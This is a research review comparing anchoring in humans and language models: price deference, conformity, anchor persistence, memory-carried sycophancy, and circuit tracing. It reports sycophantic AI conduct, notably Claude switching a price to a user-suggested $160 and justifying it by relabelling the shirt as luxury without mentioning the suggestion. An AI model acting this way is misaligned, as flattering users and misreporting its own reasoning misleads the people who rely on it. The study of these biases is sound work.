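Claude accepted a price of $160 for the shirt within five challenges in 83 per cent of conversations. It accepted $10, which was less than the shirt cost to make, in only 13 per cent. GPT never accepted either price. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48, then changed to $160 after hearing that an intern had suggested it. Claude justified the new price by reclassifying the shirt as a luxury product and did not mention the intern.

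For the higher suggestions, Claude nearly always either kept its original price or adopted the suggested one. People often do the same in judge-adviser experiments, so their average weight of 0.39 on advice can also come from a mix of kept and adopted answers. But people keep their own answer far more often than Claude did when a plausible price was challenged.

These results don't show that the question "Are you sure?" is enough by itself, because the message always repeated the suggested price. The message also introduced the price with "In fact", which implies that the first answer was wrong, while the original prompt used the more neutral "Please also note", so timing may explain only part of the difference. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also left out a third model, Gemini 3 Flash, whose answers were unstable and showed little response to the suggestions. The results from the two remaining models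 may therefore overstate how common deference is.

Claude's behaviour also seems to conflict with Gemma's, since Claude abandoned its first answer even though it could see it. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Gemma was asked about a city's latitude, which has one correct value, while Claude's task involved prices, where many answers are defensible. Gemma's advice also came from another model with a stated accuracy, whereas Claude faced an objection from its user.

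### Agreeing with a group

In Bose's version of the Asch experiment, all three models followed a unanimous group of five scripted participants in less than 1 per cent of trials, unless the prompt named the experiment or gave the model an agreeable personality. People follow the group in about a third of trials.

Naming the experiment changed the behaviour of only gpt-oss-120B, which followed the group in 83 per cent of trials with lines and 39 per cent of trials with invented symbols. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B stayed below 1 per cent on both. This looks more like acting out a known experiment than yielding to pressure. The prompt may also have worked as an instruction, since giving gpt-oss-120B an agreeable personality raised its conformity to 97 per cent with lines and 86 per cent with symbols.

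Comparing line lengths is easy for a model that receives them as numbers, and confident answers are hard to change. The low rates without a label therefore don't show that these models would resist a group on harder questions.

### Is sycophancy a different thing from anchoring?

Sycophancy and anchoring can change an answer in the same way, but they seem to have partly different causes. Anchoring exists before post-training. In Owusu and Feldman's experiment, the answers of base models moved towards the slot machine's number, although nobody had trained those models to please users. Perez and colleagues (2023), cited by Kumaran and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can increase sycophancy. This may happen because models learn to agree with people when agreeing gets them higher ratings.

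The meaning of the cue also matters. Guo and colleagues found that telling a model the answer was *not* a particular option made the model less likely to choose it, so their results can't be explained by the mention of an option alone. In Jhang's tests, the strongest models ignored random numbers but moved their answers towards the same numbers when these were presented as coming from a reliable source. A model that resists irrelevant anchors may therefore still be swayed by a confident user.

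However, not all deference to an opinion is sycophancy. Gemma overreacted to another model's objections even when no user had given an opinion. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a sycophantic model would also have given too much weight to agreement, but Gemma barely did. Post-training could still contribute, because a model that has learned to back down when users object might also back down when anyone else objects.

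Guo and colleagues suggest a way of separating the contributions. They measure the effect of a hint as the change in the logarithm of the odds on the suggested option:

final effect of hint = A + B − C

A is the hint's effect on the base model. B is how much post-training changes the model's answer when the hint is present, and C is how much it changes the answer without the hint. If A is 0.5, B is 1.2 and C is 0.3, the final effect is 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 1.4, of which post-training contributed 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.

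The researchers could not calculate these parts for Qwen, Gemma or SmolLM because they lacked versions of the models from before and during training. Instead, they trained a very small model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a useless one. It learned to follow both, though the informative source still influenced it more. This shows that rewarding agreement can make a model defer to useless sources, but it does not show that commercial models learned to defer this way.

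Human judge-adviser experiments are an imperfect comparison for sycophancy because they mostly leave out social pressure. In 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues analysed, the judge dealt with the adviser through a computer, usually anonymously. The average weight of 0.39 that judges gave to advice mainly reflects how people use information, whereas a user who challenges a model's answer also expresses disapproval. A closer human comparison would be an employee whose manager questions a price and suggests another.

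To test directly whether sycophancy in models is separate from anchoring, researchers could give the base and post-trained versions of a model the same number, attributing it in turn to a random generator, a stranger and the user. If post-training increased only the user's influence, sycophancy would be a separate effect added to anchoring. If it increased the influence of all three sources, post-training would have strengthened a general tendency to follow cues.

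## How long does an anchor's influence last?

A price that people considered once can still affect what they would pay two months later, though the effect shrinks by about half. An anchor can affect a language model's answers only while the anchor, or text it has influenced, is in the context, and the effect seems to fade very little during that time. Products that store notes about their users can bring a cue back in later conversations, and in one test the notes had more influence than the original conversation.

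### Delays of minutes, weeks and months in people

In most anchoring experiments, people give their estimate seconds after seeing the anchor. Mussweiler (2001), in *The durability of anchoring effects*, had people compare a quantity with an anchor and estimate it a week later. According to Killingsworth and Izbiky, in *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, the effect was as large as it was without a delay. Blankenship, Wegener and colleagues (2008), in *Elaboration and consequences of anchored estimates*, used a similar design but found a smaller effect after a week. Yoon and Fong (2019), summarizing this research in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, note that the effect did not last at all when people had to do another mental task while considering the anchor. Neither experiment seems to have a large direct replication,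 so it is unclear whether an anchor's effect on estimates of facts lasts a week in full or only in part.

The best figures come from Yoon and Fong's own experiments on prices. In the first, 150 students said whether they would buy each of six products, such as a keyboard or a restaurant dinner, for a random price of up to $99. They then named the most they would pay, and did so again four or eight weeks later. To encourage honest answers, the researchers made one decision binding for a randomly chosen 5 per cent of students. Each extra dollar in the random price raised the students' offers by 24 cents at first and by 12 cents in the last session. These slopes can be read as anchoring indices:

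share remaining = index after the delay ÷ index at once = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 0.50

Most of the decline came in the first week, and the effect was no smaller after eight weeks than after four. The effect did not seem to depend on remembering the price. Only 41 of 146 students recalled it correctly, and the effect was about as strong in the others.

In the second experiment, with 628 people online, the index fell from 0.31 to 0.12 after a week, so about 39 per cent of the effect remained. Half of the participants made no offer in the first session, yet the random price affected their offers a week later as much as it affected the other half's. A wish to be consistent with an earlier offer therefore can't be the whole explanation. A third experiment suggests that high anchors wear off more than low ones. A week after people saw a high price, their average offer no longer differed from the average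 in a group that had seen no anchor.

No one has independently replicated these results with a study of the same quality. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) also point out in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that experiments on prices have produced conflicting results about the immediate effect. The figures of 50 and 39 per cent are therefore the share of the immediate effect that remains when there is one.

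An anchor still affects estimates after a few minutes of other questions. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had 512 people compare thirteen lengths, heights and distances with random numbers from a simulated slot machine before estimating any of them. Twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate, yet estimates were about 234 metres higher after an anchor of 1,000 than after an anchor of 1, an index of 0.23. The number from the preceding comparison had no clear effect, so people were not just drawn to the last number they had seen. The study had no group that gave each estimate right after its comparison, so how much the effect had faded is unknown.

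Two other tests of short delays found little change. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that a page break between the anchor and the estimate had a small effect or none. Killingsworth and Izbiky showed some of their 176 participants a three-minute comedy video before the estimate and found no significant difference. However, they calculated that a reliable test of such a small difference would need 1,844 people.

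### Why a week means nothing to a model

An ordinary language model does not change while people use it, because its weights are set during training. Starting a new conversation with an empty context therefore removes an anchor completely, whether a second or a year later. People cannot clear an anchor this way, because considering it may have changed what they think about the quantity they are estimating.

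While the anchor is still in the context, however, a model has better access to it than a person relying on memory. The model can use every earlier word each time it produces the next one, so the exact number is available throughout the answer, even from fifty pages back. Most of Yoon and Fong's students could no longer recall their random price after a few weeks, so its influence on them must not have depended on access to the exact number.

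An anchor can still influence a model after being deleted if an earlier answer that moved towards the anchor stays in the context. Software can also copy a cue into a new context, as it did with the older model's labels in the marketing-compliance test by Kapetanovic and colleagues.

### Within one context

An anchor's influence on a model does not seem to fade over a few sentences. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, placed an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences before a question and tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The number had slightly more influence in the first sentence, furthest from the question, than in the last. They argue that early text has more influence because more of the later text can draw on it. If their fitted decay rate of 0.0127 applies per sentence, the effect is about 9 per cent smaller in the eighth sentence than in the first (e^(−0.0127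 × 7) ≈ 0.91).

This evidence is weak for current models, because all 12 models date from 2024 or earlier and eight sentences is very little text. Wu and colleagues also say they adapted 20 questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman, whose experiment had only 15.

Their comparison with people has more serious problems. They gave 289 people an anchor either before or after some background information, and the estimates were closer to the anchor when it came first. They report an effect size of d = 0.52, within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that they had predicted from the models. However, their means and standard deviations give a d of about 0.79, and their test statistic gives about 0.76. The prediction also depends little on the models. The decay rate alone gives 1 − e^(−0.0127 × 4) = 0.05, which they multiply by a constant taken from earlier research on people. That constant would have to be between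 about 7 and 11 to produce the predicted range. The experiment may show that order affects people's estimates, but it doesn't show that people and models follow the same law.

Text that the model writes itself may not weaken the anchor either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models with increasing amounts of reasoning between the anchor and the answer, and no amount reduced anchoring. This result conflicts with the weaker effects in the reasoning tests of QwQ and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it comes from only five anchoring questions. In another condition, the models had to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This repeated the anchor closer to the answer, yet anchoring fell slightly on all five questions. The decrease was just short of statistical significance, but it doesn't support the idea that repetition strengthens an anchor.

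Whether an anchor comes before or after the model's first answer may matter more than distance. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) gave one advanced model 53 questions and incorrect claims passed on from elsewhere. When the model could not check a claim, it adopted the wrong answer in 54.2 per cent of trials if the claim came first and in 31.6 per cent if it had already committed to an answer. When the model could check fully, the rate was 4.2 per cent even if the claim came first.

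Liu treats these results as exploratory because a planned check on the model's use of tools failed. The prompts for the two timings also differed in length. Cohen and Hage-Youssef found the opposite order effect for Claude in their pricing experiment, but the wording there also changed with the timing. The two experiments therefore do not show whether an anchor is stronger before or after a first answer.

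### After a correction

A later message can withdraw a cue, but the original words stay in the context. The model then has to ignore the cue but keep any other support for the answer. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tests this with small logic problems. In one, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. The scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, and B has priority. The user then withdraws B's priority, but B is still the right answer because it has the highest score.

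On one set of these problems, several models did well when the withdrawal should have changed the answer but worse when it should not have. They tended to overcorrect, as if the withdrawal were itself evidence against the first answer. Writing out intermediate steps improved accuracy overall, but the models still abandoned some answers that were still correct after the withdrawal.

Other models have the opposite problem. *DERELAB* (2026) uses conversations in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, such as learning that a bird is a penguin and so cannot fly. On one type of problem, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43.3 per cent of the conversations where the correct answer had changed, and Qwen3-32B did so in 48.3 per cent. For GPT-5-mini and Gemma-4-31B, the rate was 5 per cent or less. Differences this large would make a single average for language models of little use.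 The models were keeping their own conclusions, which may not work in the same way as being influenced by a number someone else supplied.

A general instruction to look out for errors is less effective than a specific retraction, and in older models it left much of the influence in place. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) added false statements to questions that the models could otherwise answer and told the models to correct any misinformation. They still followed the false statements 31 per cent of the time.

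None of these three experiments gave a model a numerical anchor and then withdrew it, so there is little data on how much of an anchor's effect remains after a correction.

### From one conversation to the next

A model starts each conversation afresh, but many chatbots and personal agents now store notes about their users and add them to the context of later conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where a user's stored belief influences an answer that should not depend on it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) studies the same problem.

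Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared such notes with the full earlier conversation. They simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a question that the belief suggested a wrong answer to. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had first answered correctly. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory systems.

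| What the model saw before the question | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral dilemmas, Mem0's notes averaged about 47 tokens (words or fragments of words) per conversation, yet they had about seven times the effect of the whole conversation. Bensal and colleagues attribute this mainly to the software keeping the user's belief but dropping the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the rate on these dilemmas was 43.7 per cent when the assistant had supported the user's belief and 42.1 per cent when it had criticised the belief. The rate fell to 6.9 per cent when the user admitted the mistake in the first conversation. A correction can therefore work very well across conversations if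 it gets into the notes.

The large figures apply only to the moral dilemmas. On science and medicine, the notes added at most about 2.6 percentage points. A note about a user's moral principle can look like a preference to respect, whereas a belief about medicine is right or wrong.

An agent may also choose what to store. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models on two agent systems. In one task, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and praised a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The researchers then deleted the conversation but kept the agent's notes. In a new conversation, the agent wrote a decluttering guide for somebody else and recommended the method.

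Answers in the second conversation relied on the user's claim in 68.1 per cent of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6 per cent where it had not. The second figure is above zero because a model may favour the same view without a saved note. The gap of 32.5 percentage points may overstate the effect of saving, since an agent is probably more likely to save a claim it would have favoured anyway.

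A test on one model, MiniMax-M3, provides better causal evidence. Editing the stored notes lowered the failure rate from 36.3 to 30.3 per cent on one agent system and from 37.9 to 31.6 per cent on the other. In the main experiment, MiniMax-M3 saved the claim in about 23 per cent of runs. If it saved the claim equally often in this test, and editing helped only in those runs, then editing lowered their failure rate by about 26 points, which is not far below the original gap.

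Newer models do better in Mao and colleagues' tests. GPT-6-Sol's overall failure rates on the two systems were 15.2 and 12.7 per cent, compared with 70.8 and 53.5 per cent for GPT-5.5, and it saved claims less often. Another language model scored all these answers on a five-point scale. Its scores were within one point of a human's for 88 per cent of the answers checked. That is a loose standard, because a single point can decide whether an answer counts as a failure. The large differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

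### Measuring the same durations in both

These memory experiments used opinions and beliefs, so they cannot show whether a random number would return the same way. To compare models with people directly, researchers would ask two-step questions about half-known facts and invented items, using a high or low random anchor, and calculate what share of the anchor's effect remains after each kind of delay.

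Some models would answer immediately after seeing the anchor, after 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 words of unrelated text, or after a message withdrawing the anchor. Others would answer in a new conversation, with stored memory switched on or off. Because long texts might make answers more erratic, a control group would read the same text without an anchor. With memory off, none of the anchor's effect should remain, and any other result would point to a fault in the set-up. With memory on, the researchers would delete a random half of the stored notes, so that the model's choice of what to save could not explain the difference.

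People would answer the same questions immediately, after other questions, after a correction and after a week. To make the model's situation more like a person's, the researchers would also test it with the anchor deleted from its context but its reply of "higher" or "lower" left in. This is similar to the position of someone who has forgotten the number but remembers whether they judged the answer to be higher or lower.

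## Does the same process produce the effect in people and in models?

Nobody has yet shown that the same process produces anchoring in people and in language models. Psychologists have several competing explanations of the human effect, and the two most influential have failed important tests. Researchers have traced parts of the route from a number in the prompt to a model's answer, but they do not know what the model does with the number.

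### Explanations of anchoring in people

The oldest explanation is Tversky and Kahneman's idea of insufficient adjustment. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described it as a loop in which people check whether the anchor is a plausible answer, move a step away if it isn't, and repeat until they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks anything between 20 and 40 is plausible would stop near 20 after a low anchor and near 40 after a high one.

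The best evidence that people adjust from an anchor comes from anchors they think of themselves. When they estimate the freezing point of vodka, for example, they may start from 0°C, realise this is too high, and work downwards. In the first study of Epley and Gilovich's *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants who described their thinking mentioned adjusting from their own anchors, but not from numbers the experimenter had supplied. Simmons and colleagues (2010) argue that people adjust from supplied numbers too, but that this is hard to detect when they are unsure whether to adjust up or down.

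If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, put this into a formula, which in its simplest form is:

adjustment = number of steps completed × size of each step

If each step takes two seconds and covers 50 kilometres, a person can adjust by 150 kilometres in six seconds and by 500 in 20, so time pressure should strengthen anchoring. But it made no detectable difference to anchoring in the four preregistered experiments, which involved 898 people (the average correlation was 0.02). The most informative experiment gave 368 people questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. Those with a seven-second limit answered in 4.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.9 for the others, yet their anchoring was not significantly stronger. Two of the other experiments are weaker evidence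 because their unusual answer formats produced inconsistent anchoring or none.

Another result supporting adjustment has failed to replicate. Epley and Gilovich found, in an experiment with 48 people, that a warning about anchoring increased adjustment from self-generated anchors. Norris (2019) found no consistent effect in three samples totalling 599 people. Röseler and colleagues now reject the idea that people move steadily away from the anchor, but think people may still adjust back and forth.

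Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler's alternative, selective accessibility, concerns the facts that come to mind:

1. To decide whether a quantity is higher or lower than the anchor, people consider whether it could equal the anchor.
2. They think of facts that would fit, such as snowy winters if the anchor is a low temperature.
3. When they make their own estimate, these facts come to mind more easily than others and pull it towards the anchor.

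Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe a direct test of selective accessibility. People judged whether Germany's average annual temperature was higher or lower than 5°C or 20°C, then had to recognise words as quickly as possible. Those who had considered 5°C were faster with words such as "cold" and "snow", and those who had considered 20°C were faster with "hot" and "sun". Selective accessibility also explains why estimates of the Brandenburg Gate's height depend less on a number presented as its width than on one presented as its height.

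Later tests have gone against the theory. According to FORRT's public collection of replications, Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to reproduce a key result from Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000). Four experiments with the original kind of test and a fifth with a different method found no evidence of selective accessibility. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), Bahník asked people to name an example from the relevant category after the comparison, and the anchor did not bring matching examples to mind.

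Defenders of the theory can cite *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016). Bahník and Strack reasoned that an anchor should have no effect if the comparison only brings to mind facts that people would have used anyway, and their results supported this. But the study predates the failed replications and does not explain them. Defenders could also argue that the failed tests were too insensitive to detect the facts people had in mind. This seems less likely now that Bahník has also failed to find the effect the theory predicts.

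Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a simpler explanation, in which the anchor acts as a suggestion that people briefly believe. They set the high anchor so that 15 per cent of their calibration group's estimates were above it. Chapman and Johnson report that a much larger share of the people who saw this anchor said the true value was above it. The anchor had therefore changed people's judgement before they gave any estimate they could have adjusted.

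Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argue that an anchor changes how people use the response scale, but not their idea of the thing itself. After thinking about a wolf's weight, people may feel that 500 kilograms is a lot, so they choose a lower number for a giraffe without imagining a smaller giraffe. *Variations on anchoring* reports that Frederick and Mochon found the first estimate influenced the second only when both used the same scale. The theory does not easily explain Bahník's slot-machine experiment, where anchors still had an effect after many intervening questions on the same scale.

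The last explanation is that anchoring is a sensible way to save time. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012), a simulated judge starts from an initial value and improves the estimate in small steps. If each step takes time, the best policy may be to stop before the starting value no longer influences the estimate.

For illustration, suppose that an estimate starts 100 units from the best answer, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, and each unit of error costs one point. Another step is worthwhile only if it saves more points than it costs:

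- If a step costs 2 points, the judge should stop after 11 steps, with 9 per cent of the distance left.
- If a step costs 8 points, the judge should stop after 5 steps, with 33 per cent left.

Both decisions are optimal, but they produce anchoring indices of 0.09 and 0.33. In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, regardless of who supplied the anchor. Röseler and colleagues doubt that this task measured ordinary anchoring, because it differed so much from the usual design. The theory also predicts that paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring, but such payments mostly don't.

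### Tracing an anchor inside a model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates this list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention components pass information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other components process each token separately. The last token's activations in the final layer determine the probabilities for the next token.

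Activation patching shows which activations matter by changing some of them and keeping the rest. Huang and colleagues used three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to selected tokens, such as the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower", which changes the answer probabilities.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the saved activation for one token in one layer.

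An activation matters more if restoring it brings the probabilities closer to those of the clean run. Huang and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the divergence from the clean run is 2.0 after corruption and 1.2 after restoration, restoring the activation has reduced it by 0.8.

Huang and colleagues used this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, with ten questions that had produced anchoring. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" in the question influenced the answer only before the middle layers, and their influence was not clearly greater than that of the words naming the quantity. The model's own reply of "higher" or "lower" had hardly any influence. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it occurs mainly while the model is combining words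 and word fragments, before it processes their meaning more fully.

This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. By the middle layers, attention may already have copied the anchor's information to later tokens. Restoring the activation at the anchor token would then have no effect, even if the number affected the estimate in much later layers. The noise also corrupts the anchor instead of replacing a high number with a low one. The method therefore shows roughly where the model reads the number, but not where the number distorts the estimate.

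Testing every activation in this way requires a separate run for each one. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an approximation:

estimated effect = change in the activation × sensitivity of the answer to that activation

If an anchor changes an activation by 2, and each unit of change lowers the correct answer's lead by 0.3, the estimated effect is to lower that lead by 0.6. A single calculation backwards through the model gives this per-unit effect for every activation.

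Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, applied this method to 100 multiple-choice questions. They compared prompts containing a slot machine's number with the same prompts containing a row of Xs. Their measure was the correct answer's lead, which is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the option that matched the anchor. They scored both components and the connections between them, then checked how much of the lead the highest-scoring ones could restore:

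share recovered = (lead with selected parts restored − lead with none restored) ÷ (lead with all restored − lead with none restored)

If the lead is 1 with the anchor, 5 without it, and 4 when only the selected parts are restored, the share recovered is (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.75. Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method for connections recovered a share of 0.92 to 0.97, while the corresponding method for whole components recovered 0.60 to 0.71. This suggests that no single "anchoring component" is responsible, but the evidence is weak because connections are smaller units and also give better results on other tasks.

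The most useful finding is that high and low anchors seem to depend on largely the same mechanism within each model. About two thirds of the most important 5 per cent of connections were the same for both, and the connections selected for one worked almost as well for the other.

The important connections were mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. The Llama result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding, which came from one of the same models, but the Qwen result shows that the early layers are not always the main location.

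Post-training also changed which connections mattered. With low anchors, the top 5 per cent of connections in the Qwen base model restored 0.92 of its lead. When the researchers tested the top 5 per cent from the instruction-tuned version in the base model, those connections restored only 0.29 of that lead.

All four models are small and date from 2024. Anchoring may also work differently in an open-ended estimate than in a choice among nine options. The lead's correlation with actual movement towards the anchor ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Because the comparison prompts contained Xs, some of the connections may respond to any number, whether or not it affects the answer.

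### Measuring the anchor's contribution from outside

Valencia-Clavijo measured how much the anchor contributed to a model's answers without examining the model's activations. The prompts had four parts: an opening scene, a comparison, the final question and the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability of every answer from 0 to 100 per cent for each of the 16 combinations of these parts. The anchor's contribution to an answer is the average change in the answer's log probability when the anchor is added to a combination of the other parts.

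In six small, older models, high anchors usually raised the expected answer, but the anchor's average contribution did not always rise as well. In GPT-Neo-125M, that contribution often fell.

This mismatch may come from averaging the contributions over all 101 answers. Suppose there were only two answers, 20 and 60 per cent. A high anchor contributes −1 to the first and +1 to the second, and a low anchor does the reverse. Both averages are zero, so the measure shows no difference between the anchors, even though they have strong and opposite effects. The average is therefore not a good measure of movement towards the anchor. Valencia-Clavijo also states that the method does not reveal the model's internal mechanism.

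### Do the human explanations fit models?

Adjustment fits some of the models' behaviour. A model that knows a fact should find few other values plausible, so it should move all the way back to its own answer. With an invented commodity, almost any anchor is plausible, so the model should stay at the anchor. Bose's median indices, 0 in the first case and about 1 in the second, match this pattern, but several other explanations would also fit them. Unlike those explanations, adjustment implies that more steps should reduce anchoring, and the evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. A better test would ask a model for its range of plausible values without an anchor, then check whether its anchored estimates stop at the end of that range nearest the anchor.

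Selective accessibility fits less well. Bose found that models adopted the anchor almost completely for an invented commodity, even though there were no facts about it that the anchor could bring to mind. Small models also move towards a slot machine's number without first comparing it with anything. Huang and colleagues interpret the influence of "higher" and "lower" as a shallow form of selective accessibility, but their experiment did not test whether the anchor made matching facts more accessible. Researchers could adapt the German temperature experiment to models by measuring the probabilities of "snow" and "sun" after each anchor. They would need a control prompt that mentions 5°C in another context, because the number alone could make "snow" more likely.

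The explanation that an anchor acts as a suggestion probably fits best so far. It would explain why models repeat the anchor for invented items and why irrelevant numbers can still have an effect. Training also encourages this behavior, because a number that appears once in a document often appears again, which makes it a likely continuation when a model predicts text. If this explanation is right, an anchor should mainly raise the probability of its own value. If models instead adjust from the anchor or retrieve facts that match it, the values between the anchor and the original answer should also become more likely.

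Scale distortion predicts that changing the unit will weaken or remove anchoring. The number on a slot machine has no unit, yet it has moved small models' estimates of ages and weights, which is hard to explain with this theory. The theory also predicts no anchoring when the comparison is with an object instead of a number. To test this, researchers could ask a model whether a giraffe is heavier than a wolf, or whether it is heavier than a lorry, and then ask for the giraffe's weight in kilograms.

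Saving time cannot explain anchoring in a model that answers immediately, because the model does the same amount of computation for each token regardless of the stakes. A reasoning model, however, can write fewer or more steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash deferred less at high reasoning effort, as the theory predicts, but the experimenter chose the effort level, so this does not show that the model itself trades off time against errors.

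### Can one explanation cover different mechanisms?

Valencia-Clavijo warns that similar behaviour in people and models is not evidence of similar processes. A pocket calculator and a person working on paper both get 408 for 17 × 24, but by different methods. Llama and Qwen carry the anchor's influence in different layers, so requiring identical internal mechanisms would rule out a shared process even between two language models.

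One reply is that an explanation can describe the inference a system makes without saying how neurons or layers carry it out. For example, arithmetic explains why a person and a calculator get the same answer. Approximate Bayesian inference, as in Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman's account, could similarly explain anchoring in both people and models. On this view, both would start from the anchor and make too few corrections to remove its influence.

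The explanation is more than a new label only if it makes predictions that could fail. Confident judges anchor less, but that is not enough to support it, because a perfectly rational judge would show the same pattern. Its most distinctive claim, which is meant to explain the error, is that anchoring shrinks as the number of corrections grows. The evidence for this claim is weak for both people and models. Time pressure had no detectable effect on people in Röseler and colleagues' experiments, and longer reasoning has had inconsistent effects on models. An explanation at the level of inference could still be right for both.

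### What the explanations imply for remedies

Each explanation suggests a different way of reducing anchoring:

| Explanation | Remedy for people | Counterpart for models |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Allow more time and encourage further adjustment | Allow more reasoning steps |
| Selective accessibility | Think of facts that do not fit the anchor | Add such facts to the context |
| Anchor as a suggestion | Make an estimate before seeing the number | Keep the number out of the context |
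| Scale distortion | Answer in another unit or by comparison with familiar objects | Ask for the answer in the same way |
| Saving of time | Make thinking easier or errors more costly | Make extra reasoning cheaper |

If scale distortion causes anchoring, the anchor changes the number people give but not what they believe. It should have little effect on decisions that do not require a number, such as whether a giraffe is too heavy for a particular bridge. If selective accessibility is the cause, the anchor changes what people believe, so it could change those decisions too.

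A remedy can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. Chapman and Johnson reduced anchoring by having people think about how the object differs from the anchor, a remedy they derived from a theory close to selective accessibility. But useful facts could improve an estimate whatever had distorted it, so this success does not outweigh the failed replications that count against selective accessibility. Similarly, if listing counterarguments helps a language model, that would not show that the model anchors for the same reason as people.

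The internal evidence also suggests that developers might be able to reduce anchoring by changing a model's connections directly. Because high and low anchors act through many of the same connections, one change might reduce both effects. Developers would need to retest it after any further post-training, which may alter which connections matter.

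## What reduces anchoring in people?

Asking people why the anchor might be wrong reduces anchoring more reliably than warning them about it or paying them to be accurate. Psychologists call this method considering the opposite. It left only a quarter to a third of the effect in small early experiments, but more than half in the largest experiment.

### Experts valuing a car

In the best-known test, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000, *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*) sent an experimenter to 60 German car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. He arrived in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett with a small dent and asked whether it was still worth repairing. He gave the car's year and mileage and let the expert inspect it. He also told half of the experts that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, and told the rest 5,000.

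Each expert first said whether that figure was too high or too low. The experimenter then told half of them that a friend thought the price was too high (if it was 5,000) or too low (if it was 2,800), and asked them for arguments against the price. Finally, all the experts gave their own valuation.

| | No reasons requested | Reasons against the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate after 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
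| Mean estimate after 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |
| Anchoring index (from means) | 0.47 | 0.16 |

A third of the effect remained, but this estimate is very imprecise because each group had only 15 experts. The published statistics are compatible with almost any share from none to nearly all.

The friend's remark is also a problem, because hearing that somebody else thought the price was wrong might have moved the experts' estimates even if they had given no reasons.

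The low-anchor estimates unexpectedly moved towards the anchor. Without the request for reasons, they averaged 2,520 marks, which was already below the anchor of 2,800. Listing reasons why 2,800 was too low raised the average to almost exactly 2,800. The reasons therefore moved estimates in the direction they supported.

Reducing anchoring does not necessarily make estimates more accurate. An independent expert thought a dealer would pay 3,300 marks for the car and sell it for 4,500. Giving reasons brought both groups' estimates closer to 3,300, but it moved the high-anchor group's estimates further from 4,500.

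### Reasons for and against the anchor

Chapman and Johnson had already found similar reductions in experiments that didn't mention anyone else's opinion. In 1993 they asked students how likely it was that the United States would send troops to the former Yugoslavia within a year, with an anchor of 30 or 70 per cent. The high-anchor and low-anchor estimates normally differed by 24.0 points, but by only 6.2 points when students first wrote down a reason against the anchor. In another experiment, the anchor was the last two digits of the student's social security number, and the question was whether a Republican would win the 1996 presidential election. Giving a reason against the anchor lowered the index from 0.31 to 0.11.

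Reasons that supported the anchor made no significant difference in either experiment. Chapman and Johnson conclude that people think of such reasons anyway. For more direct evidence, they had 24 students compare each of several flats with a very good or very bad flat and then set its rent. The students had to open boxes on a screen to read about each flat's location, appearance and safety. They normally spent longest on the feature that was most similar to the comparison flat's. When the researchers asked which feature differed most, students looked at that one longer, and only about a quarter of the anchoring effect remained.

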